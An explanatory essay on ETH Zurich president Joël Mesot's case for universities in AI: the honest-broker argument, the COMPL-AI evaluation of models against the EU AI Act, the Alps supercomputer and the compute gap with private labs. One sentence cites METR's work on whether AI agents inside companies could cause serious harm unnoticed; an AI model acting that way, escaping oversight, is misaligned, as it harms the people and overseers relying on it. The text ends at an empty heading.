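# Joël Mesot on the role of universities in AI development

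## Who Joël Mesot is and what he has said about AI

Joël Mesot is a Swiss physicist and the president of ETH Zurich, one of Switzerland's two federal universities of science and technology. He took office in 2019 and leaves at the end of 2026. During his presidency, ETH Zurich opened a large public supercomputer and used it to train an open language model with EPFL in Lausanne, the other federal university. Mesot has argued that universities have a distinct role in developing and governing artificial intelligence (AI), and that Switzerland should invest in it instead of cutting research budgets. His statements on the subject are few and mostly short, and ETH Zurich's sharpest comments on it came from a colleague.

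### Career and office

Mesot grew up in Geneva, he writes in the World Economic Forum's *These 3 GenAI examples show the power of science diplomacy* (2025). He was the first in his family to go to university, he told Beauté (2024) in *I’m trying to protect the Swiss system*, an interview for Swissquote Magazine. He studied physics at ETH Zurich and finished his doctorate in 1992 with a thesis on high-temperature superconductors, according to his World Economic Forum biography. His doctoral work relied on neutron scattering, according to a separate World Economic Forum profile, *Joël Mesot*. In this technique, physicists fire neutrons at a sample and work out its structure from the way they bounce off. The profile adds that he later spent several years at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States and returned in 1999 to head a neutron scattering laboratory that ETH Zurich ran jointly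 with the Paul Scherrer Institute (PSI).

From 2008 to 2018 Mesot was director of PSI, a national laboratory where visiting scientists use large shared machines. Much of his scientific career therefore depended on equipment that no single research group could afford and governments paid for. This probably helps to explain why he used CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, as a comparison when he talked about AI.

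The Federal Council, Switzerland's government, elects the president of ETH Zurich to four-year terms on the recommendation of the ETH Board, which oversees the federal universities and research institutes. Mesot served two terms. In March 2025 he decided not to stand for a third, according to the ETH Board's *President of ETH Zurich Joël Mesot to hand over the baton* (2025). Günther Dissertori, a particle physicist and the university's rector since 2022, succeeds him on 1 January 2027. The Federal Council's *Günther Dissertori to become the new president of ETH Zurich* (2026) credits Dissertori with, among other things, bringing AI into teaching.

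The president is responsible for the university's budget and priorities, and proposes new professors to the ETH Board, which appoints them, as Hediger describes in *10 Professorinnen und Professoren an den beiden ETH ernannt*. The president is also responsible for the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) in Lugano, because it is a unit of ETH Zurich. Mesot is not an AI researcher, but he knows at first hand what it takes to pay for a supercomputer, recruit the people and defend both to federal politicians in Bern.

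As president of a university facing budget cuts, Mesot also has a stake in the outcome. In early 2024 the government wanted to save 50 million francs at ETH Zurich and pointed to the university's reserves of 1.4 billion. Mesot replied that the reserves were needed for infrastructure, according to Swissinfo's *ETH Zurich president refutes Federal Council’s claim on financial reserves*. A few weeks later he told Beauté that a 4% cut in 2025, combined with inflation and 4% or 5% more students each year, could leave the budget nearly 10% down on 2022. (The magazine prints the cut as 50 million francs a month, which must be a slip, since it would imply a federal grant of 15 billion a year.) ETH Zurich had already completed two rounds of savings and was starting another, and the number of students per professor had risen from 29 to 37 in ten years.

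Mesot called for investment in AI in the same interview in which he opposed a cut to his own institution. He may be right, but his figures need outside support. For example, he said that Switzerland gets five francs back for every franc it puts into ETH Zurich. Swissinfo reports this ratio without explaining how it was calculated, and it covers the whole university, so it cannot show what a franc spent on AI would return.

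### The Swiss institutions and projects

CSCS runs supercomputers for research. Its flagship, Alps, has more than 10,000 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, and ETH Zurich inaugurated it on 14 September 2024 (ETH Zurich, *New research infrastructure*, 2024).

ETH Zurich and EPFL launched the Swiss AI Initiative in December 2023 to build open AI models on Alps. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* reports a starting allocation of more than 10 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one hour of work by one graphics processor). The programme also has money from companies and donors, and 20 million francs from the ETH Domain, the group of federal institutions that includes both universities.

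The joint Swiss National AI Institute (SNAI) now runs this programme. The two universities announced the institute on 3 October 2024, according to The Swiss Times' *ETH Zurich and EPFL establish new national AI institute* (2024), and it is responsible for education as well as research.

ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS released the language model Apertus, Latin for "open", on 2 September 2025, the date on ETH Zurich's *Apertus LLM veröffentlicht* (2025). They published the training data and methods along with the weights (the numbers a model learns in training), according to EPFL's *Apertus*.

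### His statements on AI

Mesot wrote two of his statements himself, both for the World Economic Forum, which holds the annual meeting of political and business leaders in Davos. The fuller of the two is *Scaling trustworthy AI* (2026). The rest are interviews for different audiences. The newspaper SonntagsBlick interviewed him during the budget dispute, and The Swiss Times covered that interview in *ETH President Highlights Financial Strain Despite Federal Savings Plan* (2024), dated 11 February. Two more interviews appeared in annual reports of the ETH Zurich Foundation, which raises donations for the university: *Looking ahead*, on his plans for 2025, and *Science in an ever-changing world* (2026). His farewell interview, Walker (2026), *Welche Berufe wird es bald nicht mehr geben?*, ran on the news site watson, which took it from schweizheute.ch.

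| Date | Venue | Main point on AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February 2024 | SonntagsBlick interview, reported in English by Swissinfo | Switzerland should invest in AI instead of making large savings, and needs "a CERN for artificial intelligence" |
| 1 March 2024 | Swissquote Magazine, interview by Beauté | AI might help to lower the cost of teaching |
| January 2025 | Article for the World Economic Forum | Generative AI has great potential but also risks that call for guidance and regulation; countries and sectors should work on it together |
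| 2025 | Annual report interview, ETH Zurich Foundation | SNAI should advance the technology and also see to its responsible use |
| January 2026 | Article for the World Economic Forum | AI is a "strategic priority", and universities can act as "honest brokers" |
| 2 April 2026 | Annual report interview, ETH Zurich Foundation | Apertus is the start of AI development based on Swiss and European values |
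| 6 December 2026 | watson, interview by Walker | Subject: which occupations will soon disappear |

In 2024 Mesot talked about AI mainly as a reason not to cut research. By 2026 the Apertus model was finished, and he used it both as an example of transparency and as evidence that universities act on the principles they teach. The January 2026 article is the only one of these texts in which he sets out a general view of how AI should be governed. He wrote there that agreeing on principles such as fairness and accountability is easier than turning them into standards, methods and institutions that work worldwide and still suit different cultures. He also wanted engineers' training to include ethics, so that they learn to think about the social effects of what they build.

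The title of the 2025 article refers to three examples of generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content), but only one clearly fits. In that one, researchers from ETH Zurich, EPFL, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the ETH spin-off LatticeFlow AI translated the European Union's AI Act into measurable technical requirements and checked language models against them. Another concerns the International Committee of the Red Cross, which saved an estimated 3.6 million francs in 2023 with a planning tool from ETH Zurich; the use of machine learning to forecast medical supplies was still a new project. The third is a deep learning model that predicts short-term conflict events for United Nations peacekeepers. All three are reasonable examples of university research in the public interest, but they offer little evidence on whether a university should train its own large models.

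Mesot's concerns in the two articles are trust, transparency, regulation and access. He does not discuss the dangers that dominate much of the debate over frontier models (the most capable AI systems of their time), such as loss of human control and AI-assisted cyberattacks, or whether development should slow down.

Mesot also did not always talk about AI in his public speeches. At ETH Day in November 2024, the university's anniversary ceremony, he spoke about building bridges in a divided world and about tuition fees. The account in the ETH Board's *We need more time to reflect* includes no remark by him on AI. *Bridging worlds*, The CEO Magazine's profile of him, lists AI among the fields in which ETH Zurich works with industry.

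### Which words are his

The statement that best fits this subject comes from Christian Wolfrum, then ETH Zurich's vice president for research, in *Joint initiative for trustworthy AI*, EPFL's launch announcement for the Swiss AI Initiative, which does not quote Mesot. Wolfrum said that science must take a pioneering role in AI "rather than leaving it to a few multinational corporations". This, Wolfrum said, was the only way Switzerland could guarantee independent research and its digital sovereignty, meaning control over the digital systems it depends on. In the same announcement, Jan Hesthaven, then provost of EPFL, argued for transparency, saying that everyone must be able to understand how the models were trained and on what data.

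Colleagues were also prominent at the later milestones. The photograph of the Alps inauguration in the ETH Board's *New research infrastructure* shows Wolfrum, CSCS director Thomas Schulthess, ETH Board president Michael Hengartner and Federal Councillor Guy Parmelin. When the universities announced SNAI, Pierre Dillenbourg of EPFL explained its purpose to the press.

Mesot may well have agreed with Wolfrum, who sat on his executive board, but his own tone towards companies is noticeably warmer. The 2025 World Economic Forum article presents Google and IBM as partners in open innovation, and the 2026 one praises the AI Alliance, which Meta and IBM founded with ETH Zurich and dozens of other organisations. Mesot writes that universities can work "without commercial or political pressure", but he does not write that companies are unfit to lead.

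### The case as a chain of premises

Together, these texts suggest a five-step argument for why universities should take part in building AI. No single text contains the complete argument, and Mesot states only some of the steps, so the reader has to supply the rest.

1. **AI is among the most important developments of the century.** Mesot states this in the SonntagsBlick interview, in nearly these words.
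2. **Universities bring an independence that companies lack.** He states the part about universities in the January 2026 article. The contrast with companies is implied.
3. **To make use of that independence, universities must build and study large models themselves.** This is an inference. Mesot praises Apertus as a case of walking the talk, but he does not say that a university without its own model would be a worse judge of other people's.
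4. **Building and studying such models takes public compute, meaning computing power that the state pays for and researchers can use.** This is mostly an inference too. He named the Lugano supercomputer, and its use for AI models, as an example of research that ETH Zurich could no longer afford after the cuts. He did not compare public computing with renting capacity from a company.
5. **So the state should pay.** He states this conclusion. In April 2026 he called public funding "the foundation", while telling the foundation's donors that private gifts allow bolder and faster decisions.

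Mesot gave Beauté a general argument for public research money, which is that basic research takes too long and is too risky for companies. His example was magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), which grew out of 1940s physics research that had no medical purpose. He said the application came 80 years after the first experiments. The actual gap was about 40 years, since hospitals were using MRI scanners in the 1980s, but that wait would still deter most investors.

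The argument is hard to apply to large language models, because companies already spend far more on training them than any university could. If the state has a role to play, it is in work that companies have little reason to do or publish, such as fully documenting training data or testing models without a stake in the result. Mesot's remarks about independence and openness suggest such a role, but he does not make the connection himself.

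## Why he wants universities to be independent participants

Mesot's main reason for giving universities a part in AI is trust. His January 2026 article for the World Economic Forum opens by claiming that stable economies, democratic institutions and international cooperation all depend on trust. In an editorial that ETH Zurich published, he writes that democracy needs informed citizens, who in turn need trustworthy sources such as science. He applies much the same idea to AI in the 2026 article.

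### The honest-broker argument

Mesot argues that universities can serve as "honest brokers", or stewards of knowledge and public trust, because of their independence, scientific rigour and public mission. In this role, he says, they help to build fairness, privacy and accountability into algorithms and datasets from the start, which he calls ethics by design. They bring together experts from many fields to assess risks, develop safeguards and propose evidence-based regulation. They also act as "neutral conveners" for talks across sectors and borders.

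Independence matters most here because scientific rigor and a public mission give little reason to prefer a university as the broker. AI companies also employ rigorous scientists, and governments and charities also have public missions. Mesot states that universities are independent but does not argue for it, so the claim needs checking against ETH Zurich's own partners and donors.

In everyday use, an honest broker is a go-between that all sides trust because it has nothing to gain from a particular outcome. A regulator, by contrast, can force a company to cooperate. The European Union's AI Office, for example, can demand information about general-purpose models and evaluate them itself, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains, whereas a university can only ask. A commercial auditor is paid, often by the company it examines, and wants to keep the client. A competitor to the AI labs wants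 people to use its own model. An honest broker should have no such client or product to protect, but it has no legal powers, and companies will listen to it only if they think it is competent and fair.

### The main example: COMPL-AI

The best example of such work in Mesot's articles is COMPL-AI, the technical reading of the EU's AI Act that he described in 2025. ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI released it on 16 October 2024, according to INSAIT (2024). (Mesot also credits EPFL, but the paper lists no EPFL author.)

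The EU AI Act is written in legal terms, such as "appropriate" explainability, that a developer cannot test for directly. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) collected every duty that could apply to a large language model and sorted them under the Act's six ethical principles. They then restated the duties as technical requirements and looked for benchmarks to measure them, with scores from 0 to 1. For example, the Act requires that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, so the team wrote 74 scenarios with yes/no questions, some of them deliberately misleading, and counted how often a model correctly denied being human.

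The team ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 models. Nine were open models, and the other three were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. These are the scores for five of them:

| Model | Overall | Robustness and safety | Transparency | Diversity and fairness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
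| Mistral-7B | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Llama 2-7B | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.58 |

Small models were much less robust than large ones, and almost all models did poorly on fairness. Some scores reflect the tests more than the models. All the models got full marks for protecting users' privacy, because the benchmark could not detect memorised personal data in any of them, and zero for traceability, because none came with a built-in watermark. The team found no adequate test for corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse a system's results) or explainability.

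The paper concludes that none of the models, including popular open ones, met even the Act's non-technical requirements, mainly because developers disclosed too little about their training process and data. This is its most serious finding, and it did not depend on the benchmarks. The paper also states that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software, that its results have no legal force, and that companies might be able to show better compliance with information they keep private.

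All 12 models are now out of date, but the project continues. Its code repository, *COMPL-AI* (ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI), describes a new version that runs on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. The developers are replacing benchmarks that have become too easy and plan to cover the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. They warn that old and new scores are not comparable.

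The EU AI Office welcomed the framework, according to LatticeFlow AI's *LatticeFlow Launches AI Insights*, though welcoming it falls far short of adopting it. The EU has postponed many duties for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports, so part of what COMPL-AI interprets does not apply yet.

COMPL-AI supports Mesot's argument fairly well. It turned vague legal language into something developers can measure, and it criticised models from several large companies. Anyone can download the code and repeat the tests, so readers do not have to simply trust that the university is independent.

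### Judging other people's models while building one

When the COMPL-AI paper appeared, ETH Zurich had not yet released Apertus. Apertus 1.5 has been available in Lumo, the AI assistant of the Swiss company Proton, since September 2026 (Anchisi, 2026, *Apertus partners with Proton’s Lumo AI assistant*). This gives the researchers direct feedback from real-world use for the first time. But it also means that ETH Zurich now has a model in a commercial product, competing with other companies' models.

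This is a conflict of interest, though probably a mild one. ETH Zurich publishes Apertus openly and does not depend on income from it, but the university's reputation and its case for more funding depend partly on how well the model does. The conflict also involves the choice of test. COMPL-AI mainly criticized developers for disclosing too little about their training data, and well-documented training data is the main attraction of Apertus. The Act itself requires this documentation, but ETH researchers decided how to weight the criteria. They took a simple average, reasoning that the Act does not rank its requirements, and a company that scored badly could dispute that choice.

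On the other hand, building a model can make researchers better at evaluating models. The COMPL-AI team had a test for toxic and biased training data but could not use it on any of the 12 models because the team had no access to their data. With Apertus, researchers can find the faults in such a test before they ask companies to take it. It would be sensible for ETH Zurich to keep publishing its tests and let somebody else use them to score Apertus.

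### Partners, founders and donors

Mesot is open to universities working closely with companies. In his January 2025 article for the World Economic Forum, he writes that ETH Zurich will host discussions with many parties about obstacles to wider access to AI, and that the Red Cross project will explore AI tools from the supply chains of companies such as Amazon. He told The CEO Magazine that universities have a role in bringing people together "much more than almost any other institution". He seems to think that a university can stay independent while doing this, which is plausible but depends heavily on the terms of the collaboration.

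Mesot writes that the AI Alliance grew to over 140 members in 23 countries in its first year. In 2025 it began work with ETH Zurich's AI Ethics and Policy Network on a roadmap for open-source AI in Europe. Companies that release open models have a commercial interest in the roadmap's recommendations, so ETH Zurich cannot be fully neutral there. Membership does not seem to have softened ETH Zurich's research. Five of the 12 models in the COMPL-AI paper came from Meta, and one of them, Llama 2-7B, tied for the lowest overall score. This is only weak evidence, because published benchmarks leave researchers little room to favor a company.

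Mesot uses LatticeFlow AI as an example of what academic innovation does for regulation. It is also a business with investors, and its customers have included the US Army and Siemens, according to INSAIT's *LatticeFlow*. Its founders are Petar Tsankov, Pavol Bielik and the professors Martin Vechev and Andreas Krause. The first three also co-wrote the COMPL-AI paper. Mesot cites Krause's seat on a United Nations advisory body on AI, in the same article that cites LatticeFlow, as an ETH contribution to governance, but does not mention that Krause co-founded the company.

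LatticeFlow AI has since used COMPL-AI to criticise models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, in *COMPL-AI Identifies Critical Compliance Gaps in DeepSeek Models*, and it sells a risk evaluation service that builds on its experience with the framework. Some of the people acting as honest brokers in this case are therefore also commercial auditors. Because the company sells help with compliance, it benefits when the rules are strict and the models look deficient. That gives it an interest in the paper's results, though it doesn't make them wrong.

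The largest tie is to the foundation of Dieter Schwarz, who founded the supermarket chain Lidl. The foundation pays the full cost of an ETH campus in the German city of Heilbronn. It will fund 20 professorships for 30 years, 15 in Heilbronn and five in Zurich, according to the Swiss broadcaster SRF's *Lidl finanziert ETH*. The foundation's lawyers, Noerr (2025), report that the money also covers new university buildings. In *ETH Zurich Campus Heilbronn*, the campus's managing director, De Lorenzi (2026), says the donation is the largest ETH Zurich has ever received. In *Dank Lidl-Gründer-Spende*, Stäubli (2026) writes that estimates put it at 600 million francs.

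Mesot signed the contracts in December 2025 and opened the campus in July 2026, although the first students will not arrive before autumn 2027. The planned professorships include trustworthy AI and cybersecurity, subjects on which he wants universities to be honest brokers. He told Times Higher Education that the partnership allows AI research "to an extent that would not be possible with regular ETH funding and structures". That is a good reason to accept the money, but part of ETH Zurich's AI research will depend on one donor for a generation as a result.

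ETH Zurich has some protection from donor influence. The Swiss constitution guarantees freedom of research and teaching. The university's executive board approved the profiles of the new professorships, according to ETH Zurich Foundation's *ETH Campus Heilbronn*. The donor also has less opportunity to threaten to withdraw from a 30-year commitment than from a grant that comes up for renewal every year or two.

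The same foundation pays for 41 professorships at the Technical University of Munich. The German science news service idw reports that those gifts come without conditions, under a code that rules out donor influence on research and teaching. ETH Zurich is unlikely to have accepted worse terms. But such a code protects professors' conclusions more than their choice of research topic, and the gift has already influenced the subject and location.

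ETH Zurich also wants more donations. In November 2026, ETH Ambassadors' *Why Philanthropy Matters More Than Ever for ETH Zurich* presented them as a way to turn bold ideas into research.

Influence can also come through jobs. American technology firms recruit many of the AI specialists whom ETH Zurich and EPFL train, according to Netzwoche's *Big Tech buhlt um die besten KI-Talente der Schweiz* (2026). A doctoral student who hopes to work at one of these firms has a reason to soften any criticism of it, whoever pays for the research, and rules about donations don't change that.

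### What independence is worth without access

Even an independent university can evaluate only what it has access to. The COMPL-AI team tested closed models through the same interfaces that customers use. Some tests did not work through these interfaces, and in a few cases the team had to copy scores from the companies' own reports or other official evaluations.

Other organisations now see much more. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, none of which is a university. The four publish independently, though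 OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These assessors have given up some independence, since the companies choose whom to let in and on what terms. In return, they can examine things that outsiders cannot. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers, for example, whether AI agents working inside a company could cause serious harm without anyone noticing. A university with only a customer's access cannot study that. It will also tend to assess a new model only after the release, too late to influence the decision.

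For questions like these, access is probably worth more than complete independence, provided that the assessor is free to publish unfavorable findings. Universities can still do useful work without such access. They can examine any model whose weights are public, and METR itself did not need a company's help to evaluate models from DeepSeek and Qwen in 2025. They can study how people use AI and how it affects them. They can also improve the tests, which COMPL-AI showed to be weak on privacy and copyright, and assessors inside the companies could then use the improved tests.

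Universities might also gain inside access to AI companies. Under the EU's code of practice, developers of the riskiest general-purpose models should work with independent evaluators, according to WilmerHale's *Another EU AI Act Milestone* (2025), and a university could offer to be one. Mesot's two articles do not discuss whether companies should give universities such access.

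## Public supercomputers and the gap with private labs

Researchers need a company's cooperation to study its model, but with enough computing power they can train their own. Mesot made his best-known call for public investment in AI in the February 2024 SonntagsBlick interview about the federal budget.

### The February 2024 interview

Mesot rejected the idea that ETH Zurich could cover a cut of 50 million francs from its reserves of 1.4 billion, and he estimated the total shortfall at about 10%, Swissinfo reports. The cut accounts for less than half of that shortfall, by the figures he gave Beauté. The reserves would cover the cut for 28 years, as the government could point out, but some of the money may be set aside for large machines, which have to be saved for over time. CSCS, for example, carries its investment budget over several years so that it can afford them, according to its *An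 engine for innovation and cutting-edge research in Switzerland* (2026). Mesot did not say how much of ETH Zurich's reserves was set aside for such purchases.

Mesot said that "we need a CERN for artificial intelligence" and that Switzerland would miss out without one. He added that cuts to education and research would hurt the country in 10 or 20 years. He gave the Lugano supercomputer as an example, saying that in future "we will no longer be able to afford this basic research".

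That warning is more convincing about running Alps than about buying its hardware. A federal programme pays for the hardware and ETH Zurich covers the operating costs, according to *Synergise. Strategise. Realise*, a May 2026 report by the Swiss Science Council, which advises the government on research policy. A cut to ETH Zurich's budget therefore makes Alps harder to run but does not directly cancel its successor.

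Mesot cited patents and spin-offs to support his claim that each franc invested in ETH Zurich brings five francs back. He told Beauté that ETH researchers founded a record 43 spin-offs in 2023. Ratios like this usually come from economic impact studies, which add up the jobs, purchases and companies that a university supports and divide the total by its public funding. If his figure does too, it measures the total economic activity the university supports, not how much Switzerland would lose if ETH Zurich had 50 million francs less, or what the money would have earned elsewhere.

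### What a "CERN for AI" could mean

CERN's member states, 23 by Swissinfo's count, jointly fund pure research using machines that none would build alone. For AI, the comparison could mean more national spending, a shared European laboratory or an international facility open to everyone.

Mesot's call, which invoked CERN, is best read as a case for more national spending. He made it while arguing against a Swiss budget cut, and Swissinfo's account includes no partner country, site or price. The reference to CERN is slightly odd, because many countries fund CERN together.

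A European laboratory would be closer to the original. Mesot gave this reading some indirect support three weeks later, when he told Beauté that Switzerland needs nearby partners for some problems, such as keeping the electricity grid stable, which it has to solve with Europe, not China. At the time Switzerland was outside the EU's research programme, Horizon Europe, and its researchers could not coordinate large European projects, which he considered a serious loss.

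The EU has since planned something similar, the Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE). The Swiss Science Council reports that it will be a virtual institute that pools computing power, data, talent and research funding. An EU call for a pilot project in 2026, reproduced by Ideal-ist, also aims to pool resources and advance the state of the art in AI. RAISE would coordinate resources its members already have, whereas CERN built new machines.

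The interview gives little support to a facility open to everyone, because Mesot's concern was that "we" would miss out. But less than a month earlier, Switzerland had launched a small version of such a facility, the International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN). Its founders include the Federal Department of Foreign Affairs (FDFA), ETH Zurich, EPFL, CSCS, the Finnish computing centre CSC and Data Science Africa, an association of African data scientists. Under the plan described by ETH Zurich (2024), researchers submit projects and use only resources they could not otherwise get, including time on Alps and on LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland. They have to make the results public and be open about models and training data.

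ICAIN began with three pilot projects with Data Science Africa to help farmers cope with climate change, according to the FDFA's *Swiss Confederation at the heart of an initiative for global access* (2024). At a session in July 2025, speakers also presented a medical model and a model for international humanitarian law, both developed with the Red Cross. Digital Watch's *Democratizing AI* (2025), a summary of the session, says Mary-Anne Hartley, who leads the health and humanitarian work, called the network a "CERN for AI". The ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) describes a partnership with AI Singapore that uses the Swiss language model to develop AI for Southeast Asia.

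ICAIN has partners and some prototypes, but its scale is hard to judge. The FDFA's *How Switzerland became a global hub for artificial intelligence* (2026) describes it as a platform on which governments, international organisations and researchers can build AI "on their own terms", but does not give the number of users or GPU hours. ICAIN has to borrow time on its members' computers, whereas CERN runs its own accelerators.

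### What Alps is and who uses it

Alps has 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips and roughly 3,000 AMD processors, and water from Lake Lugano cools them, according to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *Merlin-7*. Alps reaches 434.9 petaflops (quadrillion calculations per second) on the benchmark behind the TOP500 list of supercomputers.

TOP500 records show that Alps entered the list in sixth place in June 2024, when it was only partly built, and was eighth a year later. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) put it tenth in June 2026, and the top ten had not changed by November (TOP500, 2026). Alps is as fast as it was at the end of 2024, but others have installed faster machines. The leader, LineShine in Shenzhen, is five times as fast as Alps.

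The ranking is a poor guide to AI computing power, though. Its benchmark measures how fast a computer solves a huge system of linear equations at high numerical precision, but AI training mostly uses lower precision. Many companies also never submit their AI clusters for ranking.

Figures for the cost are less certain. Wikipedia's *Alps (supercomputer)* gives an investment of about 100 million francs and an operating budget of 37 million for 2024. In a discussion of Alps's power consumption, Euronews (2024) reported that CSCS director Thomas Schulthess estimated it would cost 15 to 20 million francs just to keep the machine running. If the Wikipedia figures are right and Alps runs for five years without a pause, it costs about 57 million francs a year, or 60 centimes per GPU hour. The true cost per hour used is higher because no computer is busy all the time. For comparison, many of the institutions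 the Swiss Science Council interviewed consider cloud computing from the largest providers unaffordable.

AI researchers share Alps with many other users. The Paul Scherrer Institute, which Mesot used to direct, runs its own virtual cluster there for about 90 research groups. MeteoSwiss computes its weather forecasts on Alps, and CSCS operates a cluster for data from CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Researchers from any country can apply for free computing time, which CSCS awards after peer review. Very occasionally, one group gets the whole machine, as in August 2024, when a team from the Paul Scherrer Institute used it for 20 hours to calculate the properties of about 20,000 crystal structures.

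The Swiss AI Initiative holds its own calls for proposals, and winners of its *Large Grants* programme get a year of computing time on Clariden, a virtual cluster within Alps. The third call allocated 8.5 million GPU hours, according to the initiative's *4th Call for Large Projects*. Proposals for the fourth call were due in September 2026, and AI safety was among the preferred topics.

The initiative's first allotment was 10 million GPU hours. Immo Invest's *A global centre for artificial intelligence* reports that the plan was to use them within 12 months.

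- One GPU would need about 1,140 years, since a year has 8,760 hours.
- 10,000 GPUs would need 1,000 hours, or about 42 days.
- All 10,752 Grace Hopper chips together provide about 94 million GPU hours a year, so the allotment was roughly 11% of annual capacity.

This is a very large grant by academic standards. But it equals about six weeks' use of the full machine, shared among all the initiative's projects, while a company can dedicate a whole cluster to one model for months.

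### How large the gap is

When the Swiss AI Initiative started, CSCS announced that Alps would give Swiss scientists "the sort of computing power only available to the world's biggest tech companies". That comparison is now out of date. The largest operating AI data centre in September 2026 was Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with an estimated 946 megawatts of IT power, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*.

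| Site | Power | Colossus 2 is larger by a factor of |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alps, measured for the TOP500 | 7.1 MW | 133 |
| CSCS, current electricity supply | 11 MW | 86 |
| CSCS, after the largest possible upgrade | 25 MW | 38 |

Electric power is only a rough measure of computing power. Newer chips do more computation per watt than those in Alps, so the real gap is probably larger. The last row matters most for future policy because it shows that no successor to Alps in the present Lugano centre could come close to matching the private labs.

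Companies also lead universities in model development. They produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60% in 2023, according to Stanford University's *AI Index 2025 Annual Report*. Universities remained the leading source of highly cited research despite having less computing power.

The Swiss Science Council asked 13 Swiss organisations in higher education and four foreign supercomputing centres about their computing resources. The Swiss institutions described theirs as limited, quickly outdated and often insufficient for AI research. Some AI experts work partly for industry because companies give them enough computing power "without question". Most of the institutions are also losing AI specialists to industry, but they blame low salaries and insecure jobs, which more computing power would not fix. The Council gives no figure for the shortfall in computing power.

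Mesot did not compare ETH Zurich's computing power with that of private labs in either of his early 2024 interviews. But if, as he told Beauté, the job of universities is to do the basic research that companies find too risky, Alps only has to be large enough for the experiments researchers want to do, and does not have to match Colossus 2. Researchers have used it to train a language model, Apertus, from scratch. However, some behaviour appears only in the most capable models, which nobody can train on Alps.

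### Electricity and the case for building abroad

Schulthess does not believe that Switzerland can close the gap at home. According to Swissinfo's *Swiss supercomputing chief advocates overseas relocation of data centre*, he said in an interview that the country will never operate data centres of several hundred megawatts like those of Microsoft or Google. Swiss institutions gave the Science Council a similar assessment, saying that energy is too expensive and that suppliers could not deliver enough of it.

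This is a serious objection to a purely national "CERN for AI", but not to public compute. Schulthess wants Switzerland to keep its own resources for innovative pilot projects and to build capacity in northern Europe, where hydroelectric power is plentiful. His model is LUMI, which 11 countries, including Switzerland, set up in a former paper mill in Finland that already had power and cooling.

One proposal in the Science Council's report is for Switzerland and partner countries to build a very large computing centre together, with public and private money, in a place with enough energy. They would train base models there, and each country would then refine them at home. The proposal suggests using the fast data connections that countries already have to CERN. Its model is the EU's planned "gigafactories", which should each have about 100,000 advanced AI processors, nearly ten times the number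 of Grace Hopper chips in Alps. This is a more concrete "CERN for AI" than anything Mesot described in the interview.

The main drawback is political. Schulthess complained that Switzerland could no longer play its full part in LUMI after breaking off talks with the EU on a framework agreement. Relations have since improved, at least in computing, where the EU's supercomputing programme has chosen a Swiss project that includes Alps as a partner site for its "AI factories". But a shared centre abroad would always give Switzerland less control than a machine in Lugano, and control was one of Wolfrum's main reasons for the Swiss AI Initiative. Some of the foreign centres saw the gigafactories as the future, while others thought industry was driving them and universities had too small a role.

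### Complaints from other universities

Interviewees told the Science Council that the Swiss AI Initiative mainly benefits the ETH Domain, although it presents itself as national. Some also said that it is very difficult to get time on Alps, the public supercomputer, through the regular programme.

These are perceptions, and the report does not break down GPU hours by institution, which would be the obvious way to check them. The rules let researchers at any Swiss public research institution lead an application for a large grant. The Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW), which is outside the ETH Domain, has taken part from the start, according to its *Successful launch of the “Swiss AI Initiative”*. Use may still be unequal, because a university with many AI specialists will probably write more and better proposals.

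The Council proposes a national system with several tiers:

- **International and national supercomputing**, with Alps, LUMI and better access to the largest machines abroad.
- **A national centre for ordinary high-performance computing**, for the many researchers who do not need a supercomputer. Switzerland has no such service. Switch, the foundation that runs the universities' network, could expand to provide it.
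- **Regional centres** at the universities, with AI experts who help researchers find the right machine.

An independent board appointed by the Federal Council would plan the system. The Council also wants CSCS to be governed independently of any single institution's interests. Some of the foreign centres recommended taking CSCS out of ETH Zurich altogether. Separately, the ETH Domain's own reform plans would move it into a new digital unit.

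Mesot wants universities to be trusted because they are independent, but other universities doubt that ETH Zurich's supercomputing centre, CSCS, serves them equally, which complicates his case. Moving CSCS would reduce ETH Zurich's influence somewhat, but it could strengthen the argument for public money, since more of the country would have a reason to support it.

### Dependence on Nvidia

Alps is publicly owned but still depends on American suppliers. Nvidia makes its most important chips for AI, AMD supplied the rest of the processors, and HPE supplied the system. Alps therefore does not provide digital sovereignty if that means control over the whole supply chain.

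Owning its chips gives CSCS limited independence, because no cloud company can raise the rent or decide who may use them. Swiss institutions told the Science Council that they prefer in-house computing for privacy, sovereignty and predictable costs. CSCS also bought at a good time. The Paul Scherrer Institute reported in 2025 that Nvidia chips cost twice what CSCS had agreed to pay three years earlier.

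The same price rise will make Alps harder to replace, and the Science Council warns that supercomputers quickly become outdated. Alps will remain useful for many projects after it stops being competitive, and some interviewees suggested passing older hardware on to researchers with smaller needs. But keeping public compute competitive requires regular government spending on new machines.

### Paying for the next machine

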